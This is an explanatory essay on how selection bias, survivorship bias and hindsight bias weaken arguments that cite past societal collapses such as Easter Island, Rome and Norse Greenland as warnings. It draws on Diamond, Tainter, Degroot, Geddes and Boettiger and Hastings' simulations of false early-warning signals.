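# Selection and hindsight bias in using past societal collapses as warnings

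## What does a past collapse prove when it is cited as a warning?

A societal collapse is a large and lasting breakdown in which a society's population shrinks, its political order falls apart, or its institutions and economy become much simpler. Scholars dispute which of these losses a collapse requires. They commonly apply the word to the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya cities in Central America, the Norse settlements in Greenland, and Easter Island in the Pacific. Outside archaeology and history, people mostly encounter these cases as warnings. A cautionary precedent is a past case cited to warn that something similar may happen again. People have long cited such precedents. In *Introducing Collapse* (2017), the archaeologist Guy Middleton reads Plato's Atlantis as an invented one, a drowned empire meant to make the Athenians reconsider their own ambitions.

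Two errors can weaken an argument that cites a past collapse as a warning. Selection bias occurs when a writer picks cases because they ended badly and leaves out societies that survived the same troubles. Hindsight bias occurs when knowing the outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. How much either error weakens the argument depends on what the writer wants the precedent to prove and what the writer means by "collapse".

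### Which societies count

The best-known popular book on the subject is *Collapse*, by the geographer Jared Diamond (2011, revised from the 2005 edition). Diamond defines a collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, that covers a considerable area and lasts for an extended time. He admits that the cut-off is arbitrary. In a later summary, on RealKM's *Collapse* page, he leaves out the American downturn of 2008 and the fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846–51 because, he says, most people would not call such temporary declines collapses. Excluding Ireland is odd, because its population went on falling for decades after the famine and has never regained its level of the early 1840s. Diamond's definition, applied strictly, would probably include it.

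In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) treats collapse as a political process and defines it as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A complex society has steep inequalities of wealth and power and many different social roles. "Rapid" means within a few decades. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or climbing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes Charlemagne's Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire building. Population is not part of the definition. A collapse may cause depopulation, but huge numbers of people can also die without one. Middleton notes that the states of medieval Europe outlived the Black Death.

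A third proposal, from *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), is that a society collapses when it loses the capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, such as food, shelter and security, and cannot easily regain it. The definition is based on an analogy with a collapsed house, which no longer serves its purpose, is damaged as a whole, and cannot be repaired without rebuilding.

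Whether the Byzantine Empire collapsed in the seventh century depends on the definition of collapse. The empire slashed the size of its government, and its economy reorganised around self-sufficient manors. Tainter later wrote that this simplification "rejuvenated" the empire, which lasted until 1453. Yet Steel and colleagues point out that a large, quick loss of complexity is a collapse under Tainter's own definition. The same seems true under Diamond's, since a drastic drop in complexity is enough for him. Under the basic-needs definition, Byzantium did not collapse, provided that most of its people still had food and protection.

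Tainter could reply that Byzantium became simpler without dropping a whole level of complexity. Steel and colleagues think this misses the difficulty. If simplifying can save a society, they argue, then collapse cannot consist in simplifying. That seems right if "collapse" is meant to name a disaster, but it may not matter to an archaeologist who only wants to describe what became of a state.

People who cite a past collapse as a warning mean a disaster, but some definitions of collapse also cover events that were not disasters. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo observe in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse by the usual standard of simplification, and that most people would celebrate it. A writer can easily choose cases by that standard and then treat them all as disasters. The Western Roman Empire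 certainly broke up as a political system, but this doesn't show that most of its people went hungry as a result. Middleton reports that many archaeologists think collapses hit elites hardest and peasant farmers least, at least in some ways. Specialists similarly disagree about whether the Maya case shows collapse or resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock and reorganise while keeping its core identity.

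### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped down, the argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Society X had feature F.
2. X collapsed.
3. F caused the collapse.
4. We have F.
5. So we are at risk of collapse.

The environmental writer Lester Brown, one of Middleton's examples, argued roughly that irrigation filled Sumer's fields with salt, that the Maya felled too many trees and lost their soil, and that both societies ran short of food and collapsed. He warned that rising carbon dioxide could now shrink grain harvests and bring down global civilisation. But neither Sumer nor the Maya fell to rising carbon dioxide, so premise 4 is true only if F is something broader, perhaps "damage to the basis of its own food supply". A broader F is easier to find in modern societies, but also in past societies that never collapsed.

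The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces one version of it to Aristotle. In his example, Thebes suffered from its war against its neighbours the Phocians, so war against neighbours is an evil, and therefore Athens would be wrong to fight its neighbour Thebes. One case supports a general rule, which then settles the new case. The five lines above also need a rule, something like "societies with F tend to collapse", but the list omits it, so a writer can make the argument without having to defend the rule.

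The philosopher Mary Hesse set two conditions that are a better test of such an analogy than the number of resemblances, many of which are irrelevant. The shared features must be causally related to the outcome, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as a little too strict, since a strong statistical correlation can sometimes support an analogy when nobody knows the cause. But a single collapse can't establish a correlation, so the analogy depends on premise 3.

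Premise 3 is hard to establish. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, reviews the usual explanations of collapse and finds that most name a cause that was also present when societies did not collapse. Rome had faced barbarian attacks before, the Minoans of Crete had been through earlier earthquakes, and every society has social conflict. In Roman's view, someone who blames the last invasion or the last revolt is therefore cherry-picking. Diamond similarly asks whether the invaders changed or Rome did, since Rome had held off northern invaders for over a thousand years.

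This does not rule F out as a cause. Diamond argues that many societies depleted their forests and soils but survived while the climate was favorable, then collapsed from the combination of depletion and a worse climate. If he is right, F mattered only together with some other factor G. Premise 4 must then include G as well, because a society that has F without G may be in much less danger.

Premise 4 also has problems. Diamond lists technology, globalisation and modern medicine among the factors that put us at lower risk than past societies, but he also lists all three, along with our far larger population, among those that put us at higher risk. Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse*, think differences in size, wealth and technology make generalising from ancient cases very uncertain. They prefer to study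 the risk where it is already visible, for example in small island states.

### Three jobs for a precedent

Sometimes writers cite a past collapse only to show that collapse is possible. Tainter quotes the classicist Wilamowitz's remark about Rome, "Civilization can die, because it has already died once," and himself calls Rome an "irrefutable illustration" that even powerful civilisations are vulnerable. A collapse cited this way is an existence proof, a single case showing that something can happen but not how often.

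One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, provided that it really is a case of that thing. We don't have to know why Rome fell, and it doesn't matter that the writer picked Rome because it fell, since a deliberate search is a good way to find out whether something has ever happened. But Rome proves only that a powerful agrarian empire can disintegrate. To conclude that an industrial society can do the same, we also need some reason to think that the differences between them do not protect us.

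A single past case, used to show that something can happen, also proves very little. On Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses the use of such cases in arguments about AI. He says they refute only an opponent who claims to be completely certain, which few people do. He compares this to the lottery, where you can be very confident that you will not win, and a story about somebody who did gives you no reason to be less confident.

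The second job is to illustrate a mechanism. Diamond describes a typical chain in which a growing population farms its land more intensively and spreads onto poorer land, which degrades until people have to abandon it. Food runs short, people fight over what is left, and the hungry overthrow their rulers. Eventually the population falls and the society loses much of its complexity.

A case needs much closer evidence to support a chain like this than to serve as an existence proof. The steps must have happened in the right order, and rival explanations must fit the record less well. There must also be some reason to think the same steps could happen in sequence today. A comparison with a society that faced similar pressure but ended differently helps, because it may show where the chain can break. Diamond's own examples include Japan and the small Pacific island of Tikopia, which faced deforestation,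 learned to manage their forests and survived.

A well-supported mechanism gives people a reason to take a danger seriously and investigate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this modest kind of plausibility from a claim that something is probable, and many analogies aim only to show plausibility. Diamond's opening chapter is an example. He compares two dairy farms, each with the grandest barn in its district, a short growing season and distant markets. Huls Farm in Montana is thriving, while Gardar Farm, once the manor of the Norse bishop in Greenland, has been empty for more than 500 years. Diamond concludes only that rich societies, too, face growing environmental and economic problems and should not underestimate them. He says the comparison does not show that Huls Farm or the United States is doomed.

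Third, a writer may cite a collapse to support a claim about how often something happens, such as that most societies that do this collapse, or that a society in our position probably will. One case cannot support such a claim, however thoroughly someone has studied it. *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring, 2004) defines a case study as the intensive study of a single unit with the aim of generalising to a larger set, so it is reasonable to study Easter Island closely to learn about other places. But close study does not show how typical Easter Island was. A writer has to look at societies with F that collapsed, societies with F that did not, and societies without F to find that out. Diamond accepts much of this. He calls it "dangerous to generalize from one society", and says that only a comparison of many societies with different outcomes could be convincing.

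A long list of collapses is not much better evidence than a single collapse if the writer went looking for collapses. Alexander illustrates this with a war between two evenly matched countries that could be compared in a hundred respects, so each is bound to be ahead in some. If one country is Russia and a partisan reports that it has good tanks, you learn almost nothing, because a partisan would have found something to report in any case. You would learn a little if someone picked a respect at random and Russia came out ahead.

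Much of the confusion over cautionary precedents probably arises when a writer proves that collapse is possible and the reader concludes that it is likely. Rome is only one case, but Tainter suspects that fear of collapse would be much less widespread if Western schoolchildren did not all learn about it.

### The biases

Suppose a friend wants to open a restaurant and asks how risky that is. A sensible place to start is the share of new restaurants that close within three years. This share is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole group of similar cases. The group is called the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. It could be all new restaurants, those in the same town, or those run by beginners, and each choice may give a different base rate. The choice is harder with collapses, because the class might be islands, agrarian empires, or all complex societies,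 and the number of collapses in it changes with the definition.

Now suppose the friend talks only to owners who went bankrupt and learns that nearly all of them had borrowed money. Choosing cases because of how they ended is called selection on the outcome. The finding may be no reason for alarm, because owners who are still in business, whom the friend has not asked, may have borrowed just as often.

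Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some filter. For example, someone might visit the restaurants that have been on the high street for thirty years, find the owners cheerful, and decide that catering is a safe trade, because the restaurants that failed are no longer there to visit. Optimists about the future run the same risk when they judge new technologies in general by the ones that proved safe.

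Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. When a restaurant closes, the neighbours agree that the site was hopeless, though hardly any of them said so when it opened. Diamond comes close to this bias when he asks why some past societies failed to see troubles that, "one would think in retrospect", must have been obvious. Yet he also writes that when Norse Greenland was at its peak, its decline seemed as inconceivable as America's does now. Both remarks can be true if the signs appeared later. To show that they did, a historian would have to find out what the Norse could see at the time, without reasoning back from the fact that their farms were later abandoned.

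## Why are the same few collapses cited, and which societies are left out?

Popular writers on collapse often cite Norse Greenland, Easter Island, the Classic Maya and Rome. *Navigating polycrisis* (2023), a study of how past societies responded to a changing climate, notes that scholarship on past environmental crises usually focuses on a few well-known cases of apparent collapse. Easter Island is a useful example of how a case joins this list, because writers turned it into a warning fairly recently and said in print what they wanted it to teach.

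### From mystery to warning

For much of the twentieth century, popular writers on Easter Island mostly wanted to know who had made its statues. The island has hundreds of them, many weighing tens of tons, and the first European visitors could not see how people without heavy timber or strong rope had raised them. The Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl attributed the statues to settlers from South America in the 1950s, and the Swiss writer Erich von Däniken attributed them to stranded extraterrestrials in the 1960s.

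Peiser's *From Genocide to Ecocide* (2005), a polemic against the ecological explanation of Easter Island's collapse, traces that explanation to the archaeologist William Mulloy, who suggested in 1970 that deforestation might have ended the statue building. John Flenley and Sarah King found better evidence in the 1980s. Pollen in sediment cores from the island's swamps showed that a forest, including a now-extinct giant palm, had covered the island before people arrived. This explained where the islanders could have found timber, but raised the question of what had happened to the trees.

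Four writers did the most to popularise an answer: the historian Clive Ponting, the archaeologist Paul Bahn, Flenley, and Diamond in his 1995 magazine article *Easter's End*. Their dates and numbers differ, but they tell much the same story.

Twenty or thirty Polynesians land on a forested island more than 3,000 kilometres from South America. They plant gardens, multiply, and divide into clans under rival chiefs, who compete by raising ever larger statues on stone platforms near the coast. The islanders fell many trees to move the statues, and more for fuel, houses, gardens and canoes. Rats that came with the settlers gnaw the palm nuts, so the forest does not grow back, and eventually no big trees are left.

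Archaeologists have challenged much of the story of Easter Island's collapse, including the claim that it happened before Europeans came. In that story, the islanders have no timber or rope left to move statues, and hundreds stay in the quarry. Without seagoing canoes they cannot hunt dolphins, whose bones made up about a third of those in their early refuse heaps. Rain and wind carry off the exposed soil, and harvests shrink. Warriors overthrow the chiefs, the clans fight and topple one another's statues, and people turn to cannibalism. The population, which authors put at 7,000 to 20,000 at its peak, is down to two or three thousand when the Dutch explorer Jacob Roggeveen reaches the nearly treeless island on Easter Day 1722.

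Ponting opened *A Green History of the World* (1991) with a chapter called "The Lessons of Easter Island", and in its first paragraph he describes the island's history as "a grim warning to the world". At the end of the chapter he compares the island to the earth, which also has limited resources and offers its people no practical means of escape. When he revised the book in 2007, he updated every chapter except this one, so new readers got his 1991 account of the island.

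Bahn and Flenley compared the island to the Earth in their title, *Easter Island, Earth Island* (1992). The linguist Jacques Guy, who reviewed the revised edition in *El Gigante is a huge letdown on return trip* (Times Higher Education, 2004), noticed that they had toned down the doomsday warning in their conclusion. The revised book still offered "an urgent and sobering message for our own times", as quoted in PBS's *The Fate of Easter Island*. Flenley also saw a close match between the island and the forecasts of the Club of Rome, whose model predicted famine and war as population rose and resources shrank, according to NZSM Online's *Global Lessons from Easter Island*. The same article mentions a Hollywood film then in production on the island, whose makers had reportedly replaced an ending based on one of Heyerdahl's theories with a battle over whether to fell the last tree.

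In 1995, Diamond concluded that Easter Island is "Earth writ small". He saw one crucial difference, that the islanders had no histories of other doomed societies to learn from, while we do. He told the story again in The New York Review of Books in 2004, and in *Collapse* a year later. By then he had moved the island's settlement from about 400 to about 900, and had some of the forest lasting into the seventeenth century rather than all of it disappearing in the fifteenth. He called the lesson "chillingly obvious" both before and after these revisions. The new dates didn't change the lesson because it depends mainly on the trees disappearing before the society collapsed.

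These writers disagree about what the islanders knew. Ponting thinks they must have realised what was happening, since anyone could walk round the island in a day or so and look at the forests. Flenley, according to NZSM Online, believes they felled the last tree knowing it was the last. Diamond suspected in 1995 that the forest shrank too slowly for most people to notice, and that chiefs, carvers and bureaucrats whose jobs depended on felling trees would have overruled anybody who objected. Writers can therefore use the same island to show that people are reckless, that gradual change is hard to see, or that vested interests block reform, which must have helped the story to spread.

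The Easter Island story also became more extreme as it spread. Peiser quotes Robert May, then president of the Royal Society, who in 2005 cited a lecture by Diamond on populations that denied the damage they were doing and "were eventually wiped out", with Easter Island as the example. In Diamond's published accounts, the island's population crashes but does not die out. By 2009 the economic historian Barzin Pakandam, who accepted the story, described it in *Why Easter Island Collapsed* as conventional wisdom with a few dissidents. *Earth's Future and Easter Island*, a page of course notes from UC San Diego, introduces the island as a case often used as a fable about the planet.

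Easter Island's isolation is a respectable reason for choosing it as an example. In *Collapse*, as Peiser quotes it, Diamond writes that isolation makes the island the clearest example of a society that destroyed itself by overusing its own resources. No neighbour could have invaded it or stopped trading with it, so there are fewer rival causes to rule out. Isolation also makes the island look like a planet in space. But most societies can trade, move away or ask a neighbour for help. The Easter Islanders could do none of these, so their history is a less reliable guide to what usually happens.

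### The survivors in *Collapse*

Diamond writes that seven chapters cover some of the "clearest, most familiar, most striking examples of past collapses". Choosing such cases is reasonable for a popular book, but a case is usually familiar because earlier writers have already picked it. A reviewer in American Scientist thought that Diamond had selected most of his cases for their "salutary value", and had added Montana and New Guinea because he liked those places and already knew something about them.

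Diamond does, however, include societies that survived. His book has a chapter on successes, which covers Tikopia, the highlands of New Guinea, and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The Tikopians, he writes, managed their resources in minute detail and regulated the size of their population, and their island is still productive after 3,000 years. Iceland was long the poorest and most ecologically ravaged country in Europe, until its people learned from experience and protected what was left. In a newspaper article quoted at length in *How societies succeed or fail* (Abbott, 2005), Diamond adds the German landowners of the sixteenth century, who also saw their forests shrinking and dealt with the problem.

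Some of this comes close to the comparison a sceptic would ask for. *Notes on Jared Diamond's 'Collapse'* reproduces a passage in which Diamond lists societies that had trouble with deforestation. Four of them (Highland New Guinea, Japan, Tikopia and Tonga) learned to manage their forests and went on prospering. The other three (Easter Island, Mangareva and Norse Greenland) did not, and collapsed.

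The book is still lopsided. By American Scientist's count, it has three chapters on the Norse and only six pages on highland New Guinea. Near the end, in a passage that Rollins College's *Diamond's warning* quotes, Diamond returns to the Easter Islanders and the Classic Maya and hopes we will learn from their mistakes. He could as easily have reminded readers how the Tikopians sustained life on their island.

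The accusation fits many retellings much better. In his 1995 article *Easter's End*, published ten years before the book, Diamond mentions the ruins of the Khmer, the Maya and the Anasazi but no society that saved its forests. PBS's version, based partly on his 2004 essay, mentions no such society either. BuildingGreen, a publication for the building trade, drew on the 1995 article and concluded that the island "shows us that limits are real". People who know the story from versions like these may never have heard of Tikopia.

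At least one early reader, the philosopher Arne Naess, noticed the gap. In *A Green History of the World* (Naess 2005), a 1994 essay on Ponting's book, he admired the Easter Island chapter and added that we can also learn from history how some societies did not destroy their resources.

### The Dutch exception

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, came to suspect that his own field had the same gap. The field studies how climate changes affected past societies, and much of it concerns the Little Ice Age, a cool period often dated from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. Historians had linked the cold to what they called a "fatal synergy" of famine, epidemic and war.

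Degroot, in *Little Ice Age Lessons*, recalls that he began his doctorate expecting to show that the Dutch Republic had suffered like everywhere else. But he was working in Canada, and the easiest sources to get were logbooks from Dutch ships, which other scholars had digitised. So he asked how the weather affected daily life aboard ship rather than what caused a famine. The effects he found were subtle and often contradicted his expectations. By the end of the doctorate, he described the Republic as an "exception" to the general crisis.

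Then a landmark book in the field listed the Dutch among the societies that had shared in the crisis. Degroot began to wonder whether the Republic was as exceptional as he had thought, or whether historians had overestimated how widely people felt the crisis and had systematically overlooked stories of adaptation. Calling the Republic an exception had made this possibility hard to see, because each historian who finds a society that coped can label it an exception and keep the rule about crises intact.

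Dutch resilience, however, depended partly on hardship elsewhere. Dutch merchants bought grain around the Baltic and sold it at "lucrative profits" wherever bad weather had caused shortages, according to the environmental news site Grist. The Dutch case therefore does not show that crises elsewhere were mild, and historians would need to be careful about counting the Republic as evidence against a general crisis.

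Degroot later led an international team that reviewed the field in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (*Nature*, 2021). According to Grist, the team counted 168 studies of the Little Ice Age in Europe from the previous twenty years, of which 77 per cent (about 130) emphasised catastrophe and 10 per cent (about 17) emphasised resilience.

These percentages depend on a judgement about what each study emphasises, and a study of a famine may also describe how people got through it. The percentages also do not prove bias by themselves, because if most European societies did suffer disasters in these centuries, most studies ought to be about disasters. Showing that 77 per cent is too high would require a separate estimate of how often disaster struck. The count does show that readers of this research will seldom come across a society that coped.

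### How collapses get noticed

Grist asked Degroot why stories of adaptation get so little attention. He suggested that people would rather explain why a catastrophe happened than why one didn't, and that when many scholars make this choice, the whole field ends up focused on disaster. Even if each historian describes a real famine accurately, their books together will give a poor idea of how common famines were.

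Ruins also attract attention. Diamond opens *Easter's End* with the deserted cities of the Khmer, the Maya and the Anasazi, and remarks that nobody can see them without asking what became of their builders. A town that people never left gives visitors much less reason to ask, since newer houses have mostly replaced its old ones. Diamond also writes that everybody on the Pacific islands of Pitcairn and Henderson either left or died. Those Polynesian societies ended far more completely than Easter Island's did, yet few people have heard of them. Easter Island's statues probably explain much of this difference, since the size of the disaster can't.

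Written records also have gaps. Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The history of climate and society* that people who wrote about past weather usually described extremes rather than averages, and that their records tend to be patchy unless an institution archived them. The societies with such institutions were often large farming states, which a failed harvest could hurt badly.

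In *IHS Climate in Context*, a 2020 article, Degroot thinks the whole subject has been distorted by selection biases that favour agrarian empires, particularly periods when their agriculture was in trouble. Archaeologists have found that hunter-gatherers and early farming villages lived through climatic shocks as large as those in some of the most alarming forecasts for this century, and sometimes took advantage of them. These people left few texts, so historians who work mainly from texts tend to miss them.

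Researchers also study places where they can work easily and where they already expect to find trouble. The best test of this comes from a neighbouring subject, the link between climate change and violent conflict. Critics had complained that researchers in that field chose places because conflict had occurred there, which is selection on the outcome, and favoured places that were convenient to study, which is known as the streetlight effect. Nobody had shown that this pattern existed until *Sampling bias in climate-conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018) systematically reviewed the literature and found a streetlight effect.

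This doesn't prove that researchers who study ancient collapse do the same, but they have at least as much reason to, since excavation is slow and expensive and a famous site already has maps, dates and published research. Choosing convenient sources doesn't always lead researchers to study disasters, though. Degroot started with ships' logbooks because he could read them before he was able to travel to the Netherlands, and his work on them turned his attention away from the famines.

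### Looking for resilience on purpose

Degroot's team did not choose its cases at random either. Around 2018, Degroot noticed that more of his students were repeating what he calls "Doomism", the belief that climate change will inevitably bring society down. He thought historians were partly to blame, because the Doomists were reading the field's books correctly. He applied for a grant to bring together scholars who studied resilience, and planned an article presenting many examples of it. At the workshop, his colleagues proposed telling more complex stories about the past, and he suggested that these could often be about resilience too. He then asked other scholars for more examples, mainly from parts of the world that historians had most often linked to disaster.

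This also selects cases by their outcome, but the outcome is survival rather than collapse. Grist describes some striking examples. Farmers in the eastern Mediterranean expanded their fields and herds when the cooling of the sixth century brought them more rain. Mojave communities in what is now California got through alternating drought and heavy rain by trading pottery and baskets for their neighbours' maize and beans. The team sorted such cases into five "pathways" by which populations survived and sometimes thrived.

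The method is sound for studying how societies cope, since such a study has to include some that coped. Looking in regions with a reputation for disaster makes the test harder. A few good counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that a changing climate always ruins a society. The team were also unusually frank about the weaknesses of their evidence. When they checked their case studies, they found that many, including Degroot's own, had the faults they were criticising in other people's work, and they revised them.

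But cases chosen because a society survived cannot show how often societies survive or collapse, and neither can cases chosen because a society collapsed. Degroot accepts part of this, and writes that the article certainly did not disprove that climate change had disastrous effects on past societies. He made a stronger claim to Grist, saying that it would be rare for a whole society to collapse in the face of climate change. He may well be right, but he could not learn how rare collapse is from cases he had asked for because they were resilient.

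At one stage the project included an analysis that did not choose episodes by how they ended. Degroot and the palaeoclimatologist Kevin Anchukaitis compared long runs of staple food prices from China, India and several parts of Europe with reconstructions of temperature and rainfall. If cold or drought regularly led to hunger, prices should have followed the weather. They found no correlation from decade to decade, and none between temperature and prices from year to year. Unusual rainfall coincided with higher prices in only a few extreme years. Their colleagues warned against reading too much into these results, since prices do not always reflect harvests and growing trade between markets may have reduced the effect of bad harvests on prices. The analysis was left out of the published article because space was short, but Degroot still thinks the absence of correlations could be important.

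## What goes wrong when only collapses are examined?

Someone who wants to know why societies collapse will naturally start by reading about some that did. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, calls this way of choosing cases one of the most durable conventions of her field, where people who want to understand revolutions pick one or more and study them closely. She adds that every graduate student learns in a statistics course that this breaks the rules, but few remember why.

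### Half the information

The bankrupt restaurant owners illustrated the reason for the rule. Geddes points out that if you study only countries that grew fast, you can find out what they have in common, but you also need to know whether slow-growing countries share it.

Geddes applied this to a real argument. Scholars explaining rapid growth in developing countries most often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth. The scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they had plausible reasons, for example that foreign investors want a docile workforce.

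To test the claim, she also needed countries that had grown slowly. She took nearly all the developing countries for which the World Bank had data, leaving out communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. She scored each from 1, where unions were free and often went on strike, to 4, where the state banned or wholly controlled them or where violence against workers was very severe. Then she compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often. Differences in repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

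A researcher can make this mistake without looking at outcomes. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth, so a specialist on the region could easily have believed the theory. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing East Asia was nearly the same as choosing countries for their fast growth. A writer who studies only remote islands could make a similar mistake if societies there collapse more often than elsewhere.

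Geddes showed that the five success stories were never good evidence for the theory, but she did not claim to have refuted it. Her comparison used only two variables, so a third factor could be hiding a real effect. Among the more advanced countries, there was also a hint that moderate repression went with faster growth and severe repression with slower growth, although three unusual countries (Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea) may have produced that pattern by themselves.

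Her next example is closer to the literature on collapse because it concerns a chain of events. In *States and Social Revolutions*, the sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions as the result of a sequence that begins with a military threat from abroad. The threat pushes officials into reforms, the dominant class resists, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the chance to rebel. Skocpol looked at some countries that had no revolution, including Prussia and Japan, but only to check the later steps. Skocpol had no comparison cases for the claim that foreign threats start the sequence.

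Geddes tested Skocpol's theory in Latin America, where she identified nine countries with the kind of villages and landowning class that the theory requires. She then looked for lost wars in which the loser was invaded or gave up territory, and checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years. This happened only in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. Seven other defeats led to no revolution, while Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes did not pick these countries at random, and she admits that her measure of threat was crude. Still, one revolution after eight defeats is weak support for the claim that defeat triggers revolution. Diamond's chain from overfarming to hunger to revolt is worth checking in the same way, but each link has to be checked separately, because we can't learn how often overfarming leads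 to hunger from a society that survived hunger.

### The same collapses in two different worlds

Imagine 1,000 societies, of which 100 collapsed. A historian studies only those 100 and finds that 80 of them had cleared their forests. To tell whether this is evidence that clearing forests is dangerous, the historian would also need to know how many of the 900 surviving societies had cleared theirs.

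| | Collapsed societies that had cleared | Survivors that had cleared | Collapse rate with clearing | Collapse rate without clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing was common among survivors | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Clearing was rare among survivors | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

If 720 of the 900 survivors had also cleared their forests, societies that cleared would have collapsed at the same rate as those that did not. If only 180 had, societies that cleared would have collapsed more than eleven times as often. If all 900 had, the collapse rate would be 8 per cent with clearing and 100 per cent without it, so clearing would look protective. The historian's 100 cases are the same in all three scenarios, so better excavations of those sites would not show which one is true.

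The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(collapse | clearing) = P(clearing | collapse) × P(collapse) ÷ P(clearing)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that a society collapses given that it has cleared its forests, which is the number needed for a warning. The first term on the right is the share of collapsed societies that had cleared, which is 80 per cent and is all that the historian knows. P(collapse) is the base rate, here 10 per cent. P(clearing) is the share of all societies that cleared. If clearing was common among survivors, that share is 80 per cent and the chance of collapse is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 10 per cent. If clearing was rare among survivors, the share is 26 per cent and the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.26 = 31 per cent. Finding P(clearing) for real societies requires a dataset that includes survivors.

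Readers can easily mistake "80 per cent of collapsed societies had cleared their forests" for "80 per cent of societies that clear their forests collapse", which confuses P(clearing | collapse) with P(collapse | clearing). Lawyers and statisticians call a version of this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes its best-known example, the Californian case *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But a small chance that an innocent person matches does not mean a small chance that a person who matches is innocent, because several people in a big city might fit the description and only one of them committed the crime. The state's supreme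 court reversed the decision in 1968.

According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, for example, financial markets became more variable before every known crash. Anyone who had studied only crashes would have thought rising variability was a perfect warning sign. But the study also covered less famous periods of rising prices, and in seven of them variability rose strongly and no crash followed.

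### Populations that crashed by chance

The historian in the forest example at least describes the collapsed societies correctly. The ecologists Boettiger and Hastings found that choosing cases because they collapsed can also make a case look as if it had been heading for collapse when it had not.

Some methods for predicting tipping points, where a lake, a fishery or a climate shifts suddenly from one state to another, rely on early warning signals. In theory, a system that some slow change is pushing towards a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations grow (rising variance), and each observation becomes more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). Many researchers had tested these signals on historical records of sudden shifts because they could not run experiments on events such as ice ages. Boettiger suspected that some of those shifts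 might have happened purely by chance, and that by searching history for shifts, researchers might be picking out flukes that only looked like warnings.

To find out, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population whose conditions never worsened. With n animals alive, births and deaths happen at random at these average rates:

births = eKn² ÷ (n² + h²)

deaths = en + a

Here e is the death rate per animal, a is a fixed number of extra deaths (from hunting, say), K reflects the limit that resources set, and h is roughly the population size at which additional animals stop helping one another and start to compete. With the values from the code in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* (Boettiger, 2013), births and deaths balance at about 500 animals. A population that strays from 500 tends to return unless it drops below about 250, where deaths outnumber births and it heads for extinction.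 The rates stayed fixed throughout, so these populations were not being pushed towards a tipping point that an early warning could detect.

Some of the runs crashed anyway, through bad luck, and Boettiger and Hastings picked out 266 of these. Their preprint gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the chance of a crash was either about 1 per cent or about 27 per cent. The larger total fits better with the 1 per cent chance they give elsewhere, and their follow-up paper describes the same procedure with 20,000 runs. But they also write explicitly in the preprint that 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed. The result doesn't depend on which total is right, because they compared the crashed runs with a random sample of all the runs.

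For each crashed run, they took a stretch of data that ended just before the crash, while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a window half as long as the stretch, slid the window forward, and recorded whether the two measures rose or fell. They summarised each trend with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values and ranges from −1 (always falling) to 1 (always rising). Rises and falls were both common in the random sample, but rises were clearly more common in the crashed runs. Many crashed runs showed a stronger "warning" than otherwise identical populations that had not crashed, and a second model with a different kind of population gave a similar result.

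A population far below 500 is pulled strongly back towards it, so a slow drift down to 250 would almost certainly be reversed. The populations that reached 250 therefore fell quickly, through a run of bad steps. During such a run, each value is close to the last, which raises the autocorrelation, and all of them are far from the usual level, which raises the variance. If the run fills enough of the final windows, both measures rise just before the crash. They also rise before a real tipping point, but in that case they do so because the pull has weakened.

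The effect depends on how often the populations are measured. In Boettiger's first attempt, *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (Boettiger 2012), 129 of 1,000 populations crashed, but their trends looked no different from the others' because the fatal runs ended too quickly for the observations to capture them. When he sampled more often in *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger 2012), the false warnings appeared, most strongly in the variance.

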